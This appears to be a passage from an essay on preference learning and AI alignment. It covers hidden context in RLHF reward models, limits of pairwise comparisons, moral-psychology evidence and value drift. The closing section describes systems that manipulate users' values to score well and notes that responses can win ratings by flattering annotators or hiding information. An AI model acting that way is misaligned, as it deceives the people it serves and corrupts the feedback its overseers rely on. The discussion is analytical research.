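It is harder to find a good reason for the effect of context in a 1990 experiment, a central example in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016). Some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug and then said whether they would sell it back for each of the same sums. Every student would leave with either the mug or the money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for choosers and $7.12 for sellers.

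A likely explanation is that people feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Even so, being told you already own the mug is a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly. But we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed judging people's welfare by their choices after discarding those made under suspect conditions, such as a misunderstanding of the options. Sometimes it is clear which choices to discard. Infante and colleagues give the example of customers who face complicated energy tariffs and pay more than they need to for the same supply, which hardly anyone would defend as a preference.

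Other cases are less clear. In a field experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, workers picked a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy when they chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, than when they chose after lunch. Hunger may distort the afternoon choices, or people who have just eaten may forget how much they will want a Mars bar. Whether the rule favours apples or Mars bars depends on which set of choices is discarded, so it needs a normative assumption about which condition is suspect.

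Infante and colleagues object to preference purification, their term for treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what the person would have chosen with full attention, information and self-control. In their view, it assumes that an inner rational agent with consistent preferences is trapped inside a psychological shell. Nobody has described this agent's psychology. If the agent doesn't exist, removing the effects of ownership and hunger may not leave any definite price for the mug or ranking of the snacks.

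Defenders of purification reply that it doesn't require an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how someone reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. Purified preferences could then be the person's own preferences made coherent, without any hidden reasoner who held them all along. Infante and colleagues, who had criticised the philosopher Daniel Hausman, acknowledge in their reply to him, *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), that he does not fully endorse the approach they attack.

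This is a good answer to the charge of inventing an inner agent, but coherence alone doesn't determine how to repair an inconsistency. A student who settles on $3 for the mug is as coherent as one who settles on $7. We could show her both prices and ask which she stands by. A learner can use her answer if she has one. Otherwise, any price a developer picks for her is the developer's decision, since she has no answer to discover.

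### Pooling people whose reasons are hidden

The researchers in the mug experiment knew which students were selling, but RLHF developers usually know much less about the context of a judgement. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't given to the reward model. It could be the annotator's identity, the instructions they were following or the day of the week.

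Suppose that 60% of judges value response X at 1 and response Y at 0.9, while the other 40% value X at 0 and Y at 1. X wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley-Terry model gives it a reward 0.41 higher than Y's. But the average value of X is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60, and the average value of Y is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. With a penalty strength λ of 0.1, a language model that started out equally likely to give either response would end up giving X about 98% of the time. Most judges would gain very little from this, while the rest would lose a lot.

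As in the reversed fit, the Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their share of wins when developers compare all pairs equally often. Fitting adjusts the rewards until each response's predicted share of wins matches its actual share, without accounting for how much each judge cares. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so the rewards put the responses in the same order as their shares of wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data, this holds whatever the hidden context. They call a response's average probability of beating the others its *Borda count*.

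The Borda count also depends on the menu. Suppose the developers add a response Z that every judge values slightly less than Y. The 60% now rank X, Y, Z, and the 40% rank Y, Z, X. X still wins 60% of its comparisons. Y beats X 40% of the time and Z every time, so it wins 70% on average. Y therefore gets the highest reward, although most judges still prefer X to each of the others. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda-like rules. The response with the highest reward changes with the menu, as the dinner guest's choice does, but without a good reason like hers.

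The rule can also reward dishonesty. If the 60% pretended to prefer Z to Y, Y's share of wins would fall to 40% and X would come first again.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a made-up example of who might lose out. A company trains an assistant to help school students with college admissions, using feedback from its customers. Most of these customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States pay for college. The assistant learns to mention the grant less, which slightly improves its answers for most users, but some low-income students may never find out how they could afford college.

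Hidden context doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the ranking agrees with average value if the hidden influences vary the value of every response independently and in the same way, as passing moods might. The ranking can go wrong when the context matters much more for some responses than for others, as a student's income does for information about grants.

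No method of analysing the comparisons can recover average values in general, because populations with different averages can cast the same votes. In a second population, 60% of judges might value X at 1 and Y at 0, while the other 40% value X at 0.9 and Y at 1. They would vote exactly as the original judges did, but their averages would be 0.96 for X and 0.40 for Y.

Richer questions can recover some of what is missing. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) argue that when annotators differ in ways the data don't record, they should be asked about three responses at a time. If half a population ranks the responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, the population splits evenly on every pair. So does a population split evenly between B, A, C and C, A, B. Full rankings would distinguish the two populations,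 but they still wouldn't show how strongly anyone feels, since the judges who value Y at 0.9 and those who value it at 0 both rank it second to X.

Numerical ratings would supply that information, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to them by least squares recovers the average. But this assumes that one person's 0.9 means the same as another's. The average also may not be the right target. The Borda count gives less influence to extreme values, which harms the low-income students but could protect everyone else from a small group with extreme demands.

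Developers can at least check whether hidden context is present. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each response a range of possible values instead of a single number. They used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. In one version of the method, the responses explained 89% of the variation in value when the model was trained only on the helpfulness judgements, and 77% when it was trained only on the harmlessness judgements. The figure fell to 53% when the model was trained on both without labels to distinguish them.

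The team tested ordinary reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained only on harmlessness scored the harmful answer above the safe one 4% of the time, compared with 25% for the model trained on the mixture. Scoring each response near the bottom of its range reduced the 25% figure to 13% in the best version, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness judgements fell by two percentage points. This is a useful safeguard, but a wide range shows only that something unrecorded affected people's judgements, not what it was or whether it should count.

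### Aims that a single comparison can't express

A person's answers can also mislead because of what the question leaves out, even when nothing about the person is hidden. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, propose a model that separates a person's commitments from the procedure for asking about them. In it, a person has several priorities about how an automated system should make decisions overall. Faced with a particular question, she works out what each priority implies, weighs the results, and then gives one of the answers the question allows.

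Suppose a program will award two identical grants, and the applicants are a woman's cousin and a stranger. She mainly wants each of them to get one. A researcher asks her who should get the first grant, without saying who will get the second. She wants the first to go to whoever won't get the second, so if she gives both possibilities equal weight, her wish for equality gives her no reason to choose one applicant over the other.

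Now suppose equality carries 90% of the weight in her priorities and favouring family 10%. Only the family priority affects her answers, so she leans towards her cousin for each grant. The learner concludes that her cousin should get both. By her own priorities, that plan scores 0.10, while giving one grant to each person scores 0.95.

Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way, no number of comparisons about single cases can reveal its weight. Exact cancellation is a special case, since a real person might assume that the stranger will get the other grant, but the underlying problem is common. For example, an annotator might want an assistant to be equally willing to criticise every political party, and she can't express that by choosing between two answers about one party. She could express it if she were asked about the whole pattern of decisions.

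Their model also distinguishes two reasons for being unable to choose. It adds up the evidence for each option separately. A person is indifferent if both totals are small, and in conflict if both are large and nearly equal. In Flanigan and Si's examples of a runaway trolley, choosing whether it should hit a plastic bag or an old sandwich might produce totals of 0.06 and 0.01, while choosing whether to save one's mother or 1,000 strangers might produce 0.50 and 0.45. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference, which is 0.05 in both cases, so it can't distinguish the agonising decision from the trivial one.

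Flanigan and Si simulated 40people, each with five priorities, to find out how much harm forced answers do. When undecided, the simulated people flipped a coin, followed their most important priority or favoured the candidate most like themselves. The learner's estimates of the priorities were wrong by 14–24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions lost only 0.5–2.6% of the value at stake on average, but 17–39% in the worst cases.

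The learner's error was much smaller when people could say they were undecided. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. When people had to choose an option, it was 0.16, even though the simulated people then answered exactly as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. An "undecided" answer helps because it shows that the evidence for the two options is either weak or closely balanced.

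These are simulations, and they assume that people report indecision accurately, but real annotators might press the button to avoid thinking. Some evidence suggests that the indecision itself is real. Flanigan and Si examined interviews in which 20 people each made three decisions about who should receive a kidney, and found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of them.

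### What people say matters and what they reward

Asking people directly about their priorities may not avoid these problems. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used the PRISM dataset to test how well people's stated priorities match the scores they give AI responses. Before talking to any AI models, participants had rated how important it was to them that responses were factual, creative, safe and so on. The paper compared these priorities with the scores that 1,396 people gave to 29,347 responses from 21 models.

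Chen and colleagues first matched seven of these qualities to features they could measure in the text. They counted numbers and capitalised words for factuality, for example. People who gave a quality higher priority rewarded the matching feature hardly more than other people did. The average difference was 0.09 points on a 100-point scale, and the margin of error included zero.

This could mean that people don't know what they want, but it could also mean that counting capitalised words is a poor way to measure factuality. Chen and colleagues therefore replaced the text features with other participants' opinions of how factual, creative or safe each model was. The average difference rose to 0.93 points, and it disappeared when they paired each priority with the wrong quality. So people's stated priorities correspond to something in their ratings. But the effect is small, and the models'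 reputations for different qualities were so similar that the effects of those qualities are hard to separate.

Response length, which the survey didn't cover, had the strongest influence. Among answers to the same prompt, a response that was longer by one standard deviation scored 5.6 points higher. People's priorities among the seven qualities didn't predict how much they rewarded length, but those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight later.

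The ratings don't show whether this preference for length belongs to people's values. Half of the responses had 57 words or fewer, so longer ones may often have contained more information, and participants tended to see them as more factual. If people wanted that information, a system should provide it without padding. If long answers just impressed them, a developer might want to correct for the preference.

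Ratings also depended on the type of conversation. People gave lower ratings to responses that refused or included disclaimers about being an AI, but the penalty was 1.2 points smaller when the topic was controversial. Perhaps they thought an AI model had good reason not to take sides there, in which case the change resembles the guest's restraint over the last apple. The study can't confirm this because it doesn't show why people's judgements changed.

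Personal information did little to improve predictions of what people would prefer. A model that ignored individual differences put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of people in general raised it by 1.11 points. People did differ in stable ways, especially in how much they rewarded length, but most had only about six conversations, too few to estimate one person's tastes well. The models date from 2023, so the size of these effects may have changed.

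### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that developers stop treating anyone's preferences as the target and instead build each AI system to meet the standards appropriate to its role. For a general-purpose assistant, those are the standards of a good assistant. On this view, a contractor who picks the less harmful of two responses is applying a standard rather than revealing a personal taste, and her choice is evidence of what the standard requires.

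A system's role helps settle which effects of context should count. A good tutor might withhold an answer that a good reference librarian would supply, so a system should respond differently in the two roles. But no role gives a reason to prefer a response because it appears on the left. The proposal also gives a sensible result for the admissions assistant, since a good adviser tells students about grants they could receive even if most of her clients would rather skip the subject.

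One objection is that developers also have to learn norms from people. A contractor who judges what a good adviser would say can still be careless, be misled by the wording or have no opinion. Contractors can also disagree. If 60% of them think a good adviser would leave out the grant, a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons will favour leaving it out, because the Bradley-Terry model counts their votes the same way whatever question they were asked.

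Norms do have an advantage over tastes because people can state them, argue about them and check them against difficult cases. The contractors' instructions could include the adviser's duty to mention grants, and low-income students could insist on this even if they were a minority of customers. Someone would still have to decide whose arguments prevail.

A role cannot replace preferences entirely. A good assistant gives short answers to a person who wants them, and it has to learn this preference from that person. Written standards also still allow the influences that Chen and colleagues found. Contractors who sincerely try to choose the more helpful response may still tend to choose the longer one.

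## How fixed moral dispositions are

Developers who write standards for an AI adviser, or choose a prior for a learner, have to make assumptions about people they have never asked. How much they can safely assume depends on whether people share the same moral dispositions and on how easily those dispositions change. A shared trait isn't always fixed, since people can overcome a common dislike of bitter food. Traits that differ between people can also be lasting, as with language, since people rarely lose the one they grew up with.

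The main evidence comes from studies of infants, cultures and twins. Infant studies can show whether a disposition appears before anyone could have taught it. Cultural comparisons can show how widely people share it, and twin studies can help explain why people in the same society differ. None of these studies directly measures how easily an adult's dispositions could change.

### Reaching for the helper

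*Moral judgment and action in preverbal infants and toddlers* proposes an ambitious version of nativism, in which humans have an innate moral core that stays essentially intact throughout life and constrains how later experience affects their morality. Studies of infants can provide evidence that such a core exists, but researchers would have to follow the infants into adulthood to find out whether it stays intact.

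The best-known evidence is the hill experiment in *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007). Infants chose between a character that helped a climber and one that hindered it. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper, according to HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*. If the six-month-olds had chosen at random, all 12 would have picked the helper only about once in 4,000 experiments.

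After several other teams failed to find that infants prefer helpers to hinderers, Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment in 37 laboratories (*Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*). They tested 1,018 infants and included 567 in the analysis. Of those who saw the helper and the hinderer, 49.34% chose the helper, about what we would expect from random choice.

In 2007, 26 of 28 infants (93%) chose the helper. The laboratories excluded 44% of the infants they tested, but this can't explain such a large difference. Assuming they excluded similar proportions throughout, their figure would have reached only about 72% even if every excluded infant had chosen the helper.

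This is much better evidence than the original experiment, and it removes one of the most striking reasons to believe in an innate moral core. But infants might still notice the difference between helping and hindering even if they don't reach for the helper.

### Looking longer at helping

In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025) measured where newborns looked, because newborns can't reach for a puppet. Each baby, about five days old, watched two animations side by side. In both, a grey ball twice moved up a slope and slipped back. A second ball then pushed it to the top in one animation and to the bottom in the other.

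Over two trials of up to a minute each, 18 babies looked at the helping for an average of 45.6 seconds and at the hindering for 30.1 seconds. Fourteen of them looked longer at the helping. Another 18 babies saw a version in which the first ball never moved by itself, so the second ball seemed to be pushing an object. Only six of these looked longer at the upward push.

The researchers repeated the helping experiment with 18 new babies, and again 14 looked longer at the helping. They had also planned to repeat the version with the motionless ball, but the lead researcher changed universities and lost access to newborns. The samples are small, and all the babies came from one Italian hospital. In the original experiment, the preference appeared only in the first trial, although in the repeat it appeared in both.

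Babies this young have hardly ever seen anyone help anyone, so it is difficult to explain the result by learning. It is less clear what the babies were responding to, because the helper moves in the direction the climber was trying to go and the hinderer moves against it. When the researchers replaced the climber with a motionless ball, they removed both the helping and this match in movement. Geraci and colleagues acknowledge that newborns may be drawn to agents that act in line with each other.

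Another of their experiments makes this simpler explanation more plausible. Babies watched one ball either approach another or back away from it, with no helping involved. They looked at the approach for 44.5 seconds and at the retreat for 25.1, a larger difference than the one between helping and hindering.

### Why a look or a reach is not a moral judgement

The newborn study and the 37-laboratory study can both be right, because looking and reaching measure different things. To reach for a character, an infant has to remember which one did what, want one of them and act on that, and the researcher gets a single answer. Looking time measures attention and can pick up smaller differences. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* suggests this as one reason its infants favoured helpers when other studies found no preference. Another possible reason is its ball scene, which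 may produce a stronger effect than the hill scene.

Looking is also harder to interpret, because people look longer at things they like but also at things that surprise or confuse them. In the newborn study, researchers interpreted longer looking as a preference. In another part of the 2007 experiment, the climber approached either the helper or the hinderer. Ten-month-olds looked longer when it approached the hinderer, and the researchers interpreted this as surprise. The six-month-olds looked equally long in both cases, even though they had all reached for the helper.

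Even a clear preference for the helper would not be a moral judgement. In a passage that the science journalist Jason Goldman quotes, Hamlin and colleagues claimed only that infants' evaluations have one crucial component of genuine moral judgements, which is that the infants were judging characters who had done nothing to them.

Nichols (2026), in *Moral Learning*, distinguishes the thought that people shouldn't do something from the thought that one has to stop them from doing it. An infant could like a character who helps a climber without having either thought. Infants may also treat helping as information about who is close to whom. *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships* defends this explanation, in which an infant sees that the helper cares about the climber but need not think the helper is good.

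The infant research is therefore modest evidence of an early attraction to friendly or coordinated behaviour. People who think morality is learned can accept this, since they also think learning builds on some innate feelings.

### What sixty societies approve of

Adults everywhere might have a good deal in common morally, even if infants share very little. In *Is It Good to Cooperate*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested the theory that morality is a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. They used game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's result depends on what others do, to identify seven kinds of cooperative behaviour. These are helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting possession.

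The team searched anthropologists' records of 60 societies for moral judgements about these seven behaviours. Of 962 judgements, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people could admire someone for stealing openly because it showed he wasn't afraid of others. Most of the behaviours appeared in the records of most societies, about equally often in every region. Where a behaviour is missing from a society's records, the people may not have seen it as a moral matter, or the anthropologist may not have written about it.

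Curry later ran a larger search with the philosopher Mark Alfano and the computer scientist Marc Cheong. They used a program to count words associated with each of the seven behaviours in records from 256 societies, and again found evidence of most of the seven in most societies. A word count can show that people moralise about property, but not whose property they respect or what they would sacrifice to protect it.

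The 2019 paper also collects figures from earlier surveys, which vary a great deal:

| Attitude | Societies with this attitude | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging societies favour helping relatives | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Loyalty to the local community is at least moderate | 77 of 83 | 93% |
| Loyalty to the wider society is at least moderate | 60 of 84 | 71% |
| People are expected to take revenge | 48 of 80 | 60% |
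| Vengeance by a group of relatives is legitimate | 90 of 168 | 54% |
| Vengeance by a group of relatives is a moral duty | 38 of 168 | 23% |

Approval is nearly universal partly because the seven categories are so broad. The category of returning favours and injuries includes gratitude, making amends and revenge, so a society that honours revenge and one that honours apology could both count as valuing it. Bravery and deference often conflict. If a learner's only information is that a man values both, it can't predict whether he will answer back when his boss insults him.

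Agreement between societies doesn't show that their shared moral concerns are innate, a point Prinz made about rules against violence. A learner can assume that the people it serves disapprove of theft within their own group, whether that disapproval is innate or learned. The origin would matter more if their circumstances changed, because a learned rule might disappear along with the problem it solved.

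### Agreeing on what matters but not on how much

Nichols gives examples of societies that share a concern but apply it differently. The Mbuti of central Africa think it is wrong to steal from one another but acceptable to steal from outsiders. Most societies have rules about marrying relatives, but these rules vary. Parts of Korea forbid all marriages between first cousins, while Saudi Arabia permits them. In parts of southern India, a man may marry the daughter of his mother's brother but not the daughter of his mother's sister.

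People can also share all the same concerns and still disagree about what to do when those concerns conflict. Curry and colleagues give the example of an employee who disobeys her boss to report a crime. Her coworkers may all value both obedience and the good of the wider group, but they will judge her differently if they weigh the two differently. Likewise, the family-first mother and the impartial mother both cared about their families and about strangers but usually helped different people.

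The cooperation theory does little to specify such weights. Curry and colleagues predict that people will condemn a cooperative behaviour only when it undermines a larger form of cooperation, as when thieves loyally help one another rob a bank. This condition lets them explain apparent counterexamples such as the open theft in Chuuk, but makes the theory harder to test, because people may disagree about which form of cooperation is larger.

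To measure differences in how much people give up for fairness, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues had members of 15 small-scale societies play games for money. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any positive offer, so the first would offer as little as possible.

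No society played this way consistently. But the average offer was about a quarter of the money among the Machiguenga of Peru, and more than half among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. People tended to offer more in societies where they traded more and depended more on cooperation outside the family. A high offer doesn't always reflect fairness, since a selfish player who expects low offers to be rejected will also offer more. Still, a learner that assumed a 50–50 split was the norm everywhere would have been badly wrong about the Machiguenga.

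Judgments about sacrificing one person to save several vary in a more orderly way. Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed answers from 70,000 people in 42 countries to three versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a runaway trolley can be diverted onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In the second, the side track loops back, so that person's death is what stops the trolley. In the third, someone can be pushed in front of it. In every country, people were most willing to accept the ordinary diversion and least willing to accept the push, but the share who accepted each sacrifice varied substantially between countries.

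A learner could use this pattern to infer that a man who says it is acceptable to push someone in front of the trolley probably also thinks it is acceptable to divert it. But the learner can't infer from the pattern alone whether a particular man accepts either action. The pattern also describes averages within countries, so some individuals will be exceptions.

The Max Planck Society's *Children from six cultures reliably help their peers* describes helping as a universal part of childhood that local upbringing shapes. We therefore can't tell when or how a child will help just from knowing that she is inclined to.

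### What heritability means

People in the same society have different values, and researchers use twin studies to investigate why. These studies estimate heritability, the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences.

Identical twins have almost exactly the same genes. Fraternal twins share, on average, half of the genes that vary between people. Suppose researchers ask many pairs of twins how much they value tradition, and the scores have a correlation of 0.4 for identical twins and 0.2 for fraternal twins. Identical twins have twice the genetic similarity, and this extra similarity goes with an increase of 0.2 in the correlation. The full genetic contribution is therefore twice that increase:

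heritability = 2 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4

In this example, genes account for the whole correlation of 0.4 between identical twins, and growing up in the same home accounts for none of it. If the correlation for fraternal twins had been 0.3, heritability would have been 2 × (0.4 − 0.3) = 0.2, and the shared home would have accounted for the other 0.2.

In both cases, researchers call the remaining 0.6 the non-shared environment. It includes whatever makes identical twins from the same home differ, such as separate friends, illnesses and chance events. It also includes measurement error. If a twin answers a question differently on Friday than she did on Monday, the non-shared environment looks more important, even if her values haven't changed.

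*Beyond culture and the family* (Twito and Knafo-Noam, 2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of personal values. It sorted the values into concern for others, pursuit of one's own success, openness to change, and conservation, which includes attachment to tradition. For most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The significant heritability estimates ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%. The shared family environment generally had a weaker effect, and the non-shared environment contributed to every value.

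This range is too wide to support a single figure, and it omits estimates too small to distinguish from zero. The highest estimate is doubtful unless the researchers corrected for measurement error, because it leaves only 14.3% for friends, life events and careless answers combined, which is very little for a questionnaire.

The formula also assumes that people don't treat identical twins more similarly than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If more similar treatment raised the correlation for identical twins by only 0.05, the heritability estimate would rise by 0.10. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear* points out that culture passed from parents to children can look like genetic inheritance. To separate the two, researchers may need data on adopted children or others raised apart from their biological families.

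Even so, the weak effect of the shared home is a problem for some theories of moral learning. In Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model, simulated children move their own values towards those of the people they care about. If real children did this mainly with their parents, twins from the same home should resemble each other considerably, whether or not they are identical. Children might instead take more from friends and teachers, whom twins don't always share. Twin studies also provide little evidence about the influence of culture, because both twins usually grow up in the same one.

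### Why heritable does not mean fixed

A twin study can't detect a moral disposition that everyone shares equally, however innate it is. If every parent in a country cared equally about their children's survival, and this concern were entirely innate, their questionnaire scores would differ only because of measurement error. Identical twins would be no more alike than fraternal twins, so the heritability would be zero.

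A highly heritable value can still change. Suppose a new school programme raises every child's concern for strangers by 10 points on a 100-point scale. The differences between the children stay the same, so a twin study would give the same correlations between twins and the same heritability estimate as before.

Heritability can change even when nobody's genes do. If genetic differences contribute 4 units of variance to a trait and differences in experience contribute 6, heritability is 4/10, or 40%. If children's experiences then become more alike and contribute only 2 units, heritability rises to 4/6, or about 67%, even though the genes have no greater effect than before.

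Genes can also affect values indirectly. A girl with a genetic tendency to be bold might seek out adventurous friends and learn from them to value independence. Twin researchers would count this as a genetic effect, although she would have learned other values if the only friends available in her town had been cautious.

### Miller's argument against shard theory

In *The heritability of human values*, Geoffrey Miller used heritability to challenge shard theory, which he understood to claim that everyone inherits the same few simple rewards and that experience builds all other values from them. If so, genetic differences should explain little of the variation in people's values. Heritability should also fall between birth and adulthood as experience accumulates, he argued, but for behavioural traits it tends to rise.

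Miller's argument works against the theory he describes, but the theory doesn't have to assume that everyone has identical rewards. People might inherit different strengths of the same drives, such as curiosity or a desire for approval. The learning process could then be the same in everyone and still lead people with similar genes to similar values.

This can also explain why heritability rises with age. One reader imagines a girl whose innate rewards would make authoritarian ideas appeal to her. She won't adopt them during a sheltered childhood in which she never hears them. As an adult she meets more people and reads more, so she is more likely to find the ideas that suit her. The reader admits that nobody has worked out what sort of innate reward could have this effect, so this is only a possible explanation.

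One of the two founders of shard theory replied that he would guess genes explain about half of the variation in a typical trait, values included. In his view, the theory concerns how genes influence values and doesn't predict any particular heritability, though it probably rules out extreme genetic determinism. This is a fair answer to Miller, but if the theory is compatible with nearly any heritability, twin studies can't provide much evidence for it either.

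Miller also objected to Turner's argument that genes can't directly specify a fear of death, replying that genes build a spine or a heart without first having to locate a finished one. Defenders of shard theory answered that their claim is about connecting an innate circuit to something a person learns, whereas a child's spine grows without her learning anything about spines. This answer is persuasive, but it still allows genes to influence such fears indirectly, as Pope and Turner accept.

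Miller suspects that evolution made some of the brain's reward circuits resistant to outside influence, because other people would otherwise exploit anyone whose wants they could change. This is plausible for hunger or pain, but less so for values such as loyalty to a nation, since Carruthers describes good evolutionary reasons for people to adopt their group's values sincerely.

### What a learner could assume in advance

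The evidence supports a strong prior over general concerns, so a learner could start out nearly certain that a community approves of helping relatives and returning favours, whatever the origin of this approval. If 60 independent societies all approved of something, we could be 95% confident that at least 95% of societies did, because if only 95% approved, the chance of all 60 approving would be 0.95 to the power of 60, or about 0.05. Our actual confidence should be lower, since neighbouring societies influence one another and the records don't cover every behaviour in every society. The prior for an individual should be less certain still, because members of a community may not all share its approval.

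The prior over weights should be much weaker. People in different societies give up very different amounts for fairness, and people within a society differ too. In the worked example, the correlation between identical twins was 0.4, so one twin's score would predict only 0.4² = 16% of the variation in the other's. Some of the remaining 84% would be measurement error, but even an identical twin raised in the same home would be a poor substitute for asking the person directly.

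A learner could safely assume a few comparisons between particular cases, such as that people find it easier to accept diverting a trolley than pushing someone in front of it. It could also treat some verdicts as very unlikely, such as approval of harming one's own children for no reason. It has much less basis for predicting what someone will say when two common moral concerns conflict.

Many comparisons between AI responses involve conflicts between values. Suppose a user shares a bad poem, and one response praises it while the other explains what is wrong with it. Two contractors may both value kindness and honesty and still choose different responses. A good prior would already include the fact that both contractors care about both values, but the learner would need their answers to infer how each contractor weighs one against the other.

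## Whether values hold still while a system learns them

A system learns how a contractor weighs kindness against honesty at the time she gives feedback. She may weigh them differently a year later, and if she talks to the system every day, those conversations may have caused the change.

### How much people change

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two imaginary patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, who differed in eight respects, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The 404 people in the analysis completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, they gave an answer other than their usual one to a repeated pair 6–20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

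These departures alone don't show that anyone's values changed. A person with fixed values who follows the Bradley-Terry model will depart from their usual answer 20% of the time if the reward gap is 1.4, and 6% of the time if it is 2.75. The models that the researchers fitted to each person's answers in each session provide better evidence. Two sessions' models agreed less the further apart the sessions were, whereas random slips should reduce agreement by the same amount whatever the interval. So some people's way of deciding probably drifted within a fortnight.

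Some participants gradually used fewer of the eight features. A participant might stop counting past crimes because she has decided that they shouldn't matter, or because she is tired of judging patients. Keswani and colleagues want AI systems to follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but her choices could be the same in both cases.

Change over a lifetime is easier to see. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review research finding that adolescents are especially sensitive to rewards and peer approval, while older adults give more priority to emotionally meaningful relationships. Abstract values such as security, achievement and benevolence seem to last longer than particular wants. Long-term studies also find that people's personalities shift, on average, towards greater self-control during adulthood. But personality traits aren't values, and an average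 can hide people who change in opposite directions.

### A change in people or a change of people

Gallup polls found that the share of American adults who thought the law should recognise same-sex marriages rose from 27% in 1996 to 71% in 2023. A population's opinion can change without anyone changing their mind, because young people become adults and old people die. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart explained much value change this way, arguing that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives.

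Generational replacement alone is unlikely to explain the marriage figures. Suppose that half of the adults in 2023 had been too young for the 1996 poll. Even if all of them approved, and the older half had stayed at 27%, overall approval would have reached only 63.5%. For overall approval to reach 71% without anyone changing their mind, 42% of the older half would have had to approve from the start. Younger adults were more favourable in 1996, so this half started above 27%, but the newcomers weren't unanimous. Many people must have changed their minds. Some of them may have cared about fairness all along and changed only their beliefs about gay couples.

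If opinion changes only because new generations replace older ones, a profile of one user stays accurate, but developers need new contractors from time to time. If individuals change their views, the profile goes out of date too. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that personalising an assistant doesn't solve this, because the assistant still takes the user's currently inferred preferences as its target.

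### When a system can change the values it serves

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, studied what happens when the system itself causes the change. Instead of one fixed reward function, their model has a whole family of them, and which one describes the person depends on her cognitive state, θ. This state includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the system's actions can alter it. The total to maximise becomes

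Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t),

where s_t and a_t are the situation and the system's action at step t. Someone has to decide which θ to use at each step. If no policy is best under every θ that the person could reach, "do what she values" has no single meaning.

Suppose a feed sends a reader either news or gossip each month for a year. She now values a month of news at 3 and a month of gossip at 2. After three months of gossip she would value news at 1 and gossip at 6, and she would stay that way. The year's total depends on which values we use to judge it:

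| Feed | Her present values | Her changed values | The values she holds each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| News all year | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| Gossip all year | 24 | 72 | 3 × 2 + 9 × 6 = 60 |

A system that serves her present values sends news. The objection is that the system would always serve the values she had when it learned them, even if they later changed. If it had learned her values after the months of gossip, it would keep sending gossip even if she began to tire of it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on the current preferences of a user, Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would encourage these patterns, which he might otherwise have come to question.

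Serving present values can also change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he became one. An assistant that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and remain one.

A system that serves the values she will have at the end of the year sends her gossip. That scores 72, while a year of news would leave her values unchanged and score 36. She will be pleased with the result, but only because the system changed the values she judges it by. Carroll and colleagues compare this to RLHF, because annotators judge a response after reading it. A response can therefore get a high rating by flattering them or hiding information.

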